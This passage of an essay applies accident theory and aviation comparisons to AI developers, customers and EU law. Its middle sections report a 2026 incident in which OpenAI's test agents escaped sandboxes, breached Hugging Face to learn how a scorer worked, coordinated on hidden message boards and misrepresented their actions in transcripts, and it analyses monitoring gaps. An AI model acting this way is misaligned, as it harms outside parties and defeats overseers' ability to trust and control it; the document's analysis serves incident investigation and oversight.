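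| Developer's own chat or coding product | Developer runs the model; user directs the task | Developer sees the exchange; user sees the results | Either | Developer; user can change some settings | Manufacturer and main operator |
| Model reached over the internet and built into a customer's product | Developer runs the model; customer runs the product | Each sees its own part | Either | Developer changes the model; customer changes instructions, tools and permissions | Manufacturer and operator of the model |
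| Model sold through another company's cloud | Cloud company runs the model; customer runs the product | Customer, and the cloud company in part | Customer or cloud company; developer indirectly | Developer supplies new versions; customer changes the product | Mostly manufacturer |
| Open-weight model that others run | Whoever hosts it | Whoever hosts it | Whoever hosts it | Whoever hosts it; developer only by publishing a new version | Manufacturer |
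| Agent acting on third parties' systems | As in the arrangement that supplies the agent; each third party runs its own system | Each party sees its own side | Agent's operators can stop it; third party can only block it | Nobody can change both sides | Depends on the arrangement that supplies the agent |

In training runs and internal research, the system stays inside the company that developed it, so the developer keeps full control. It designs and runs the system, holds the records and can switch it off. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud company can cut the power but may not know what the agents are doing. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up research, with less and less human oversight and out of regulators' sight. This was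 a warning about where the industry might go, and the paper does not measure how common the practice is. If the warning is right, a developer could have every ability in the test while its staff use few of them.

When a developer sells its own chat or coding product, it still runs the model and can alter the product, filter requests or suspend an account. The user supplies the task. With a coding agent, the user may also supply the computer on which the agent runs commands, and may have to approve some of those commands. A user who does this does part of an operator's job, often without an operator's training. The developer has less control over the results, since suspending a user's account does not restore files that the agent has wrongly deleted.

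Business customers often reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers. The developer keeps control of the model and can refuse requests or retire a version. The customer writes the standing instructions, connects the tools and decides which actions need a person's approval. The customer is usually also a manufacturer, because it has designed a product that others will use.

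In the example of the hospital whose records an AI agent deleted, control was divided among several parties. Suppose a software company built the agent on a model hosted by its developer, and a clerk asked the agent to remove duplicate patient entries. The developer's systems ran the model and could record the commands it produced, but they could not independently determine which entries were duplicates. The software company gave the agent permission to delete records and decided whether a person had to confirm deletions. The hospital ran the records system and decided how often to back it up. The clerk could have stopped the agent if the screen had shown what it was doing.

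If the model ignored a clear instruction to keep the original entries, its developer is responsible for a design fault. If the software company gave the agent unlimited permission to delete, the fault lies in that company's product. If the developer knew that its model tended to delete too much and had not told the software company, the fault lies in the communication between them. Calling any one of these parties "the operator" would hide at least one of the possible faults. However, every party can blame another, as Alaska Airlines and McDonnell Douglas could, so the test works only if investigators can examine all of them.

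Selling through another company's cloud moves the developer closer to Boeing's position. The cloud company may run the model on its own computers and handle customers' requests. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, the model's developer does not normally see those requests. The developer still supplies new versions, sets licence terms and can ask the cloud company to withdraw a model, but it depends on the cloud company and the customer to learn of problems. A developer could therefore have detailed records of a failure among its direct customers and no records of the same failure among customers who bought the model through a cloud.

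An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer can publish warnings, a licence and a better version, but it can't recall the copies, and the people who run them can remove its safeguards. The developer is therefore the manufacturer of the downloaded copies but not their operator. If it also offers the model through its own website, it is an operator there.

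An agent that acts on other people's systems involves a party that may never have agreed to it. If a travel company's agent makes bookings on a hotel's website, the hotel can see the bookings and block them, but it has no access to the agent's instructions. The travel company can stop the agent but cannot see the hotel's side. The two systems are now connected but have no common operator, and Perrow would look for unplanned interactions in that kind of connection. The hotel may also not know whom to call, a problem that European guidelines address. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, an agent that interacts with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. This helps a person whom the agent contacts, but it would do less for a website that no person is watching.

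### How far the aircraft comparison holds

Unlike Boeing, a developer that hosts its model can withdraw it from its direct customers within hours, without asking them. It can also correct a fault in every copy it runs, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to publish a service bulletin and wait for airlines to do the work. The developer therefore has less excuse than Boeing would if a known fault persists.

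Central control of a hosted model also creates a hazard, because a change can reach thousands of customers' products on the same day, including products whose designers relied on the model's earlier behaviour. Airlines modify aircraft one at a time, so they may notice a bad modification before it reaches the whole fleet. In Perrow's terms, the model is a component that serves many subsystems, so its failure can appear in several places that seem unconnected. Developers can reduce this hazard by releasing changes gradually or letting customers stay on a fixed version for a time, but they then lose some of the speed that made central control attractive.

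A developer knows much less about each job than an airline does. An airline knows the route, weather, load and crew before each flight. A developer that receives a request to write a short program may not know whether it is for a student's homework or a water company's pumps. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) discuss structured arguments that a system is safe enough in a given operational context, which they expect will often be one "in which many users can use the system in open-ended ways". Such a context is a weaker basis for a safety argument than an airline's operating manual, because many of the conditions are unknown.

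Standard risk management has the same difficulty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes its planning stage as defining a system's intended use, likely users, operating conditions and boundaries. An aircraft manufacturer can define most of these before the first flight, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to leave much of this work to its customers, who know how they will use the model but not its weaknesses.

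Some of this ignorance is a commercial choice. A developer could ask customers what they are building, limit certain abilities to customers it has checked, or forbid particular uses in its terms. These measures would reduce sales or take staff time, so most customers would probably face only light checks unless a law or an insurer required more. European draft guidance gives developers a reason to be specific about permitted uses. Mayer Brown reports that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include them. But a developer can exclude those uses in writing and still have customers who use the system for them.

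Hosting an AI model is closer to a wet lease in aviation than to the sale of an aircraft. In a wet lease, one airline supplies another with an aircraft, its crew and its maintenance, and the second airline sells the seats. The supplier operates the aircraft while the customer decides what it is used for, much as with a model reached through an API. The parallel fails where it matters most for safety, because a wet-lease crew knows where it is flying and can refuse to take off. A model can also refuse some requests, but its refusals come from training and filters that the developer designed beforehand, without seeing the customer's workplace.

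The developer of an open-weight model is the closest match to a pure manufacturer, and in some ways it is further removed from operators than Boeing is. Regulators know which airlines fly the 737, and an airworthiness directive binds every American owner. Nobody has a complete list of who runs a popular open-weight model, and no authority can make them all install a correction. Boeing also learns from defects that airlines report, while operators of an open-weight model don't have to report failures. The developer's safety work therefore has to be nearly complete on the day of release. In return, operators can inspect the model, keep a version that works and refuse any change they dislike. Airlines have similar freedoms with their aircraft, but a regulator supervises how they use those freedoms.

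Developers could instead be held to a standard from the nuclear industry. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should likewise remain responsible when others misuse their systems. The argument is persuasive for hosted models, because a developer that controls access resembles a utility that guards its plant. It is less persuasive for misuse of an open-weight model years after release, when the developer no longer controls access. One should then judge the decision to release the model. The nuclear rule fits well when someone steals a hosted model's weights. The thief can run the model with no more supervision than an open-weight model would get, although the developer never decided to release it.

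### What the law calls the parties

The European Union's AI Act uses "operator" far more broadly than Perrow did. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines an operator as "a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor". Boeing and an airline would both be operators under such a definition. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the umbrella term lets the Act set common rules for all these parties while still giving each its own duties. Because the term is so broad, a legal statement about operators may not identify who was running a system when it failed.

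Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "operators" in another sense, to mean the businesses that build products on Claude. It calls the people who talk to Claude "users". This is close to aviation's use of "operators" for airlines, and it reflects these businesses' control over instructions and tools. But the term can mislead, because these businesses do not run the model. When Anthropic says that operators are responsible for something, a reader of Perrow has to check whether these businesses could see it and stop it.

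Two narrower terms in the Act are closer to the roles in the test. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For AI systems, but not for models, putting one into service under its own name also counts. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. The provider looks like a manufacturer and the deployer like an operating organisation, but the definitions depend on names, sales and authority, not on whose computers run the model. A developer that hosts its model for a hospital is a provider, however much of the running it does. If a private person chats with the same model at home, there is a provider but no deployer under the Act.

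A business that builds a product on somebody else's model is called a "downstream provider". The definition in a table from Germany's federal network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, also covers a company that builds a system on its own model. So a frontier developer with a chat product can be the provider of a model, the provider of a system and, when its staff use the product at work, a deployer. Mayer Brown notes that companies often hold several roles at once.

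The Act partly exempts internal use, where the developer has the most control. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or a system enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts systems and models made and put into service solely for scientific research. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models says that a model can count as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to providing a product or service to others. It adds that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk. That threshold is normally 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. European law therefore covers some internal work by frontier developers, though an agent that only assists research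 might fall outside it.

Under Article 25 of the Act, which concerns high-risk uses such as recruitment, a customer can become the provider of a system by, for example, substantially modifying it. The original company then stops being the provider of that particular system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), which amends the Act, still requires the original company to supply technical documentation, give the new provider access for testing, and inform it "about known limitations and failure modes". A similar duty towards pilots would have made it harder for Boeing to leave MCAS out of the manual.

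A company owes none of this cooperation if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore free the company from having to inform a customer who ignores it, and the people affected by that customer's product would bear the consequences. American aviation rules have a similar gap, since a manufacturer need not report a defect that it attributes to improper use. The amended Act narrows the European gap by separately requiring a high-risk provider and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Neither European rule helps yet in fields such as employment and critical infrastructure, where the high-risk duties apply only from December 2027.

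The European Commission treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. Even then, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the modification would need over 3.3 × 10²⁵, more than three times the amount at which a new model is normally classed as a systemic risk. The Commission says that most fine-tuning, meaning further training for a particular purpose, will fall below this threshold.

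The rule protects small businesses from heavy paperwork and is easy to apply when the figures are known. But it is a poor guide to who changed a system in a way that matters for accidents. Removing a model's safety training can take a tiny fraction of the original computation, so a company could make an open-weight model much more dangerous without becoming its provider. Under the four-question test, that company would be a manufacturer because it changed the design, however little computation the change took. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A separate FAQ from the EU's AI Office, summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, is closer to the four-question test because it ties obligations to both the degree of modification and operational control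 over the result.

European law also sometimes distinguishes between hosted and released models. The 2026 amendments ban systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the preamble discusses what providers should do to prevent such images. For providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a web interface, this could include following up misuse and offering ways to report it. Which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the company released the system, including whether it was open-source. The principle that a provider's duties should depend on how much control it keeps would be useful well beyond this ban, but in that passage the amending law applies it to one kind of harm.

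The Commission treats open-source models differently, excusing their providers from giving documentation to the companies that build on the models. Yet documentation is one of the few ways a developer can still influence a model it has released. The justification is that anyone can examine an open model, but published weights do not reveal which failures the developer saw in testing, so the exemption could remove useful warnings. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which should include most frontier models.

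Supervision also depends on corporate structure. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the AI Office generally supervises an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group provides both the system and the model. It also supervises deployers within that group, while other deployers remain under national authorities. A developer's own product will usually have one supervisor. If a hospital uses another company's product built on the same model, the Commission oversees the model and a national authority oversees the hospital, so a warning may have to pass between regulators as well as between companies.

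American state law has concentrated on the manufacturer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Buhl and colleagues likewise use the term only for organisations that design and train complete frontier systems, and exclude those that build products on them. The California law does cover one aspect of operation, since the largest developers must send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But a cloud company does not become a frontier developer by running another organisation's open-weight model for thousands of customers, even though it is the only party that can see those copies fail and switch them all off.

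## Assessing a developer that runs its own systems

A frontier developer can run, observe, stop and change its agents inside its own company. Judging it as an operator means asking how well it uses these abilities. Perrow's account of shipping suggests examining how much the company runs and with how many people, who may stop the work, what the people in charge can see, and how they treat failures that happened to do no harm. In 2026 Anthropic published figures on the scale of its internal use, and OpenAI described how its own agents had broken into another company.

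### How much a developer runs

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The figure comes from the company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* summarises. Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The estimates draw on Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders cannot easily check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, argues that such evidence has to come from inside the companies because public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up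 AI development.

Much of this work ends up in products. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that more than 80 percent of the code entering Anthropic's production codebase came from Claude, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. An operator's mistake can therefore become a manufacturing defect, because faulty code written by an internal agent may reach customers if nobody notices it.

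Staffing is harder to judge. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. People have to review that code or leave the review to AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a future Anthropic considers possible, in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 100,000. Shipping had a much milder version of this problem when crews shrank and nobody knew whether collisions would increase. An assessor of an AI developer would want to know how many agents each supervisor is responsible for, and whether someone who understands the agents' work is on call at night.

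A developer that depends on agents also loses more by stopping them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), from November 2026, discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. If the estimate is roughly right, a developer that pauses its agents gives up much of its speed while its competitors keep theirs. It is therefore under pressure to keep them running, much as the captain of the Torrey Canyon was under pressure when he tried to save six hours.

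### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The models included a research model for internal use only and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards for the test. Each agent was supposed to run in its own isolated virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that the agents got out through flaws in an internal service for installing software. Between 11 and 13 July they used exposed login credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on its servers and copy private data.

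METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could get a passing score without solving the task. In Reason's terms, the impossible tasks were a latent failure, which the people who prepared the test had introduced unintentionally.

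OpenAI ran the agents, had their records and was the only party that could switch them off. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own side but did not know who was responsible, and it went to law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. It was in the same position as the hotel in the booking example. The agents also affected other outsiders by using the credentials of several Hugging Face users and taking over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI itself lost control of one of its research clusters for a time, but its engineers were in no personal danger, unlike a pilot or a ship's officer.

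Hugging Face also discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity. The next day it linked that activity to the intrusion and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role publicly. OpenAI told Hugging Face quickly once it knew its own agents were responsible, but it took nine days from the start of the intrusion to find that out.

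### Near misses

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a software service as an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to the same kind of test and found agents again using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

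The third warning came on 4 July, when the agents' heavy activity made the software service unavailable and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw and set up a new message board.

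In its July repair, OpenAI treated the problem as a faulty component, then restarted agents that had the same impossible tasks and the same reasons to look for a way out. The repair would have been a reasonable response to a break-in by an outsider, who might have gone elsewhere. The leaders responsible for the response did not understand the significance of the message board, although a team had seen one almost six weeks earlier, and Babcock & Wilcox had failed in the same way before the Three Mile Island accident.

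OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which comes close to Perrow's definition of a system accident. In May it was fair to say nobody had anticipated the combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and a shared service. By 5 July much of that combination had already caused trouble inside the company, so it is less convincing to call the later break-in unforeseeable. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs should have led to an earlier response, though hindsight makes those signs look clearer than they were.

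Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* discusses Scott Sagan's study of accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system, which found that organisations often failed to learn from them because safety lost out to group interests, production pressures and "'macho' values". Unlike Sagan's organisations, an AI company can search detailed records of what its agents did, but someone still needs to read those records before an accident.

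### Who may stop a run

Perrow thought that complex, tightly coupled systems created a dilemma about authority. Tight coupling calls for central decisions, because events move quickly and only the people at the top see the whole system. But complex systems also need local decisions, because the people closest to the work can best make sense of small, unexpected failures. He saw no clear solution short of redesigning the system. OpenAI faced both sides of this dilemma. The on-call staff in June knew what the agents were doing but apparently not how serious it was. The leaders who handled the July outage had more authority but did not know what the team that saw the message board in May had learned.

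OpenAI has since changed its rules. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, work continued unless somebody made the case for stopping, and the new rule reverses that default. The written rule is a substantial improvement, but a false alarm can now halt an expensive run, so staff will have a motive to classify alerts as less severe. An assessor should therefore check how often staff stop runs and how they are treated when the alarm was false.

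The authority to restart matters as much. The July tests resumed two days after responders found agents with administrator access, and before anyone understood why the agents had sought it. OpenAI says its revised procedures will specify who can approve a restart.

Stopping a model is also a technical problem. OpenAI began shutting down the tests soon after the alert of 19 July, but did not report until 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models. On 29 July it shut down another version that it had overlooked. Unlike a ship's master, who can order the engine stopped, a developer first has to find every running copy of the model. A drill would show how long this takes, which would be more informative than a policy stating that the company can stop its models at any time.

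### What the monitors see

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. This monitoring covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in, in which agents were practising attacks. Those tests also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for customers.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company was checking its monitors against an incident it had already investigated, after using what it learned to improve their detection of such behaviour. The result is much weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform against a new kind of failure.

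Anthropic's September figures describe a more complete system. An automated monitor screens every agent action on the platform before it takes effect. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

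These figures show how much Anthropic monitors but not how much it misses. A low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely do anything dangerous, or that the monitor rarely detects it. People also review just 50 of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week. If only one in a thousand of these contained a serious problem, there would be 100 serious cases a week, twice as many as people review. The automated review therefore has to rank transcripts well, which the company could test by planting known examples of bad behaviour and counting how many reach a person.

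The number of agents makes this harder. A group as large as the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board would be only 4 percent of the agents working on Anthropic's platform at a given moment, and each might do little that looked alarming on its own. Anthropic says its second system is meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which is the right aim given what happened at OpenAI.

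Agents can also corrupt the records. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated misrepresented some of the agent's actions, always on a small scale. The agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read them. Unlike these agents, the gauges that Perrow worried about misled people only by accident. A developer therefore needs some records that its agents cannot change.

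The resources a developer devotes to safety are a poor substitute for these measurements. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was about 12 percent. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that the figures are conservative, because work that helped safety and capability equally counted as capability work. The figures are some evidence of the manufacturer's priorities, but little evidence of whether the operator would notice an agent leaving its test environment.

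### Who investigates the operator

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face incident. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says it explicitly noted any redactions that were important to its conclusions. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

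The investigation's terms mattered more than its length. They excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. METR could therefore explain a great deal about the agents' behaviour, but the public depends on OpenAI for the account of how its managers responded to the warnings. Perrow complained that investigations by interested parties stop at the people at the controls. METR's investigation was independent, but it covered mainly the agents.

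METR disclosed that it worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. This influenced some of its drafting decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. The NTSB does not need an airline's invitation to investigate. A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". METR has also called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Investigators would need to run the models, read complete records and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

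Anthropic plans to go further in one respect by embedding outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its employees, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. This access does not guarantee that the public will learn what they find. In the November investigation of Anthropic, METR said that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk "were redacted". Some secrecy may be justified, since details of how a developer speeds up its research would help competitors. But the NTSB publishes full accident reports even though airlines and aircraft manufacturers also have trade secrets.

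Near misses need a simpler procedure because there are more of them. According to CNA, OpenAI began publishing regular reports in September on unexpected or unauthorised model behaviour, starting with six cases. Other developers can learn from these, but OpenAI chooses what to publish. An industry-wide scheme would probably need an independent body to receive reports, as NASA does in aviation.

### Accidents at contractors

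Other developers also had incidents in 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Meta and Google had incidents in tests run by an outside contractor, the security company Irregular.

The breaches Anthropic disclosed look more like component failure accidents than the OpenAI case does. Someone set up a test wrongly, and a model acted on real systems that should have been out of reach. The breached organisations were the victims. Anthropic was the manufacturer of the models, regardless of who set up the tests. The operator was the party that configured and ran the tests, and it had the most direct means of stopping them.

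In the contractor cases, Irregular ran the tests and could end them. If the model was on the developer's computers, the developer also ran part of the system and could cut off access. If Irregular had its own copy, the developer was closer to a pure manufacturer. Neither arrangement gives any control to an outside organisation whose systems an agent might reach.

Perrow's point that contractors' accidents drop out of an industry's statistics only partly applies here. AI developers have no accident rate for a case to drop out of, and the incidents at Irregular became known as Meta's and Google's. But a developer could soon start publishing a count of incidents on "its own systems", and could then easily leave out tests at contractors. A contractor with several clients might also have to keep their incidents confidential. The simplest safeguard is to record both the model and the organisation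 running it, so that an incident appears under both names.

Developers also differ from the petrochemical companies in hiring specialist contractors, who may run a dangerous test more safely than the developer's own staff could. Moving tests to a contractor might therefore reduce accidents while making the remaining ones harder to count.

Suppliers can confuse the record in a similar way. JFrog was the manufacturer of the software service that OpenAI's agents exploited, and had not known about its flaws. But OpenAI was the operator, because it hosted the service, decided that agents could reach it and gave them shared credentials.

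### Normalization of deviance

The advice to let the June test continue raises the possibility that OpenAI's staff had become used to strange behaviour. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described such a process in her study of the Challenger disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's rocket boosters on earlier flights, but each time the shuttle returned safely, and they came to accept damage that should have counted as violating safety norms. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance and stressed that it can happen among competent people who believe they are being careful.

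*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are subject to the same process. It names four mechanisms and illustrates them with earlier disasters. The first is production pressure. At NASA, a delayed schedule put the burden of proof on those who wanted to postpone the launch. The second is false assurance from success, as when earlier flights seemed to show that the seals were safe. The third is what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. At Three Mile Island, information about risks existed but did not reach the people who needed it. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight, as in the FAA's reliance on Boeing.

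For AI, they point to competition between companies and between the United States and China, the habit of treating good test results as evidence of safety, and the public resignations of safety researchers. They also note that developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. They conclude that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens within the procedures. If so, a new rule would do little unless the people applying it were independent of those who wanted to ship the product.

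The evidence for the paper's argument is limited. Barkett and colleagues offer no new data from inside a developer and describe their contribution as mainly conceptual. They chose three disasters because investigators had documented them well, so the cases can show how normalization works but not how often it leads to an accident. Perrow's criticism of accident investigations also applies here. Many organisations may have had production pressure and divided departments without having a disaster, and the paper does not compare them with its three cases. Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof" and that the same facts also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. Their claim about oversight is also hard to square with their description of AI governance as embryonic, because oversight that hardly exists has had little chance to erode.

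They propose a way to tell drift from learning. Researchers could compare successive versions of developers' safety policies and date each change. The changes should follow new information about risks if companies are learning, and should loosen the rules after a competitor makes a move if they are drifting. Many of these policies are public, so researchers could compare them without a developer's permission. However, a company may have both kinds of reason for the same revision.

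The incident at OpenAI, which Barkett and colleagues cite, looks more like structural secrecy than the gradual acceptance of a known danger. People cannot get used to warnings that never reach them, and the leaders who handled the July outage had not understood what other staff had seen in May. The advice of 27 June is better evidence of normalization, because the responders saw the message board and let the test continue, but one decision could be just a misjudgement. OpenAI's later pauses in training also suggest it could still react to a serious failure, if not to the smaller ones before it.

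### The comparison with test flights

A defender of OpenAI could compare the incident to a test flight. Manufacturers also fly unfinished aircraft, sometimes with fatal results, and nobody counts those accidents against the airlines or uses them to measure the finished aircraft's accident rate. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The safeguards were off because the purpose was to measure what the models could do without them. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with its commercial product's instructions and surrounding software.

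This is at least partly right about released products. We cannot infer from the incident how often a customer's agent would break into another company. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The reduction also depended on the instructions and software that OpenAI supplies with its own products, so a business that builds a different product on the same model may not get the same protection.

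The comparison does less to defend OpenAI's conduct as an operator. American rules confine test flights to open water or thinly populated areas with light air traffic, and the crew knows the risk. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and did not know about it. If a prototype aircraft crashed into a town, the manufacturer could not defend itself by saying that the aircraft was not for sale.

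Most internal use is routine work rather than testing. Thousands of agents at Anthropic write code and carry out research every day, and the company depends on the results. An airline that flew its own unfinished aircraft on a daily cargo service would be operating them, even if it called the flights tests. The 2026 incidents that came to light in tests show that developers had overestimated how well they could contain their agents. Because conditions in those tests were different, the incidents cannot be used to judge how safe the routine work is.

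Another difference from aircraft is that AI models can learn from their test runs. Some of OpenAI's research agents had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. By letting those runs continue in May and June, OpenAI as operator had helped to introduce a defect into the model it was building as manufacturer.

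## Assessing business customers and users as the operators

OpenAI built the agents that broke into Hugging Face and was the only party that could switch them off. Control is more divided when a bank connects a hosted model to its payment records and a clerk tells the resulting agent what to do. The developer still runs the model, but the bank and the clerk direct the agent's work, which nominally makes them both operators. However, they may be able to stop the agent without having any way to know when they should.

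### What an operator needs

Accidents in aviation and nuclear power suggest four conditions that a party should meet before anyone judges it as an operator, although Perrow does not list them. It has to know the system's limits. The 737 MAX pilots did not know them, and neither did the crew at Three Mile Island, who had heard nothing about the incident at Davis-Besse. The party also needs warning of changes, because experience with one version of a system can mislead people about the next. Finally, it needs time to check what the system does, and the power to refuse or stop the work.

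Meeting only some of these conditions may not help. A clerk who has to approve one of an AI agent's payments every five seconds can refuse any of them, but has no time to check which ones are wrong.

The power to stop work also depends on what happens to people who use it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply research on industrial disasters to AI. They argue that permission to raise a concern changes little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. Their example is site reliability engineering, which large internet companies use to keep services running. Managers decide in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and a team that exceeds this "error budget" has to delay its new features. Executives can often overrule the delay, but companies deliberately make that difficult. A bank could likewise set in advance an error rate at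 which its staff take an agent out of service.

An organisation can meet all four conditions while its employees meet none. The bank can test an agent for months, limit what it may do or decline to buy it, but the clerk has to use whatever the bank buys. Perrow's argument about blame mainly concerns people in the clerk's position, so an assessor should examine the bank and the clerk separately.

### What developers and the law provide

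Developers usually publish a system card with a new frontier model, describing the tests they ran and the weaknesses they found. A bank can learn from the card that the model sometimes invents facts or takes actions nobody requested. But the card won't show how often the model will misread the bank's payment records, because the developer never tested the model on them. The bank has to run that test itself, and a small firm may not have anyone with the skills to do so.

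Terms of use generally make the customer responsible for checking the output. Under OpenAI's terms, users must evaluate it for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified professional to review the output in certain high-risk uses, including some in law and healthcare. These requirements are sensible, but they don't ensure that reviewers have enough time to do the work. A developer also can't easily tell whether a customer employs enough professionals to do the reviews.

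Customers who use a model through an API can often choose a dated version, which stays the same until the developer retires it. In its documentation, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That is plenty for a simple chatbot, but a company that spent a year testing a medical product on one version would have two months to repeat the work on another. It could not keep the old version running the way an airline can keep flying an old aircraft. People who use a developer's own chat product often get less warning, since the developer can change the model or its instructions while the web page stays the same.

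The EU's AI Act fills some of these gaps. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build systems on them up-to-date documentation explaining what the models can and cannot do. But a law firm whose staff use a finished chat product is only a deployer, so Article 53 does not entitle it to anything. The product's provider has to give the firm instructions for use only if the product counts as high-risk.

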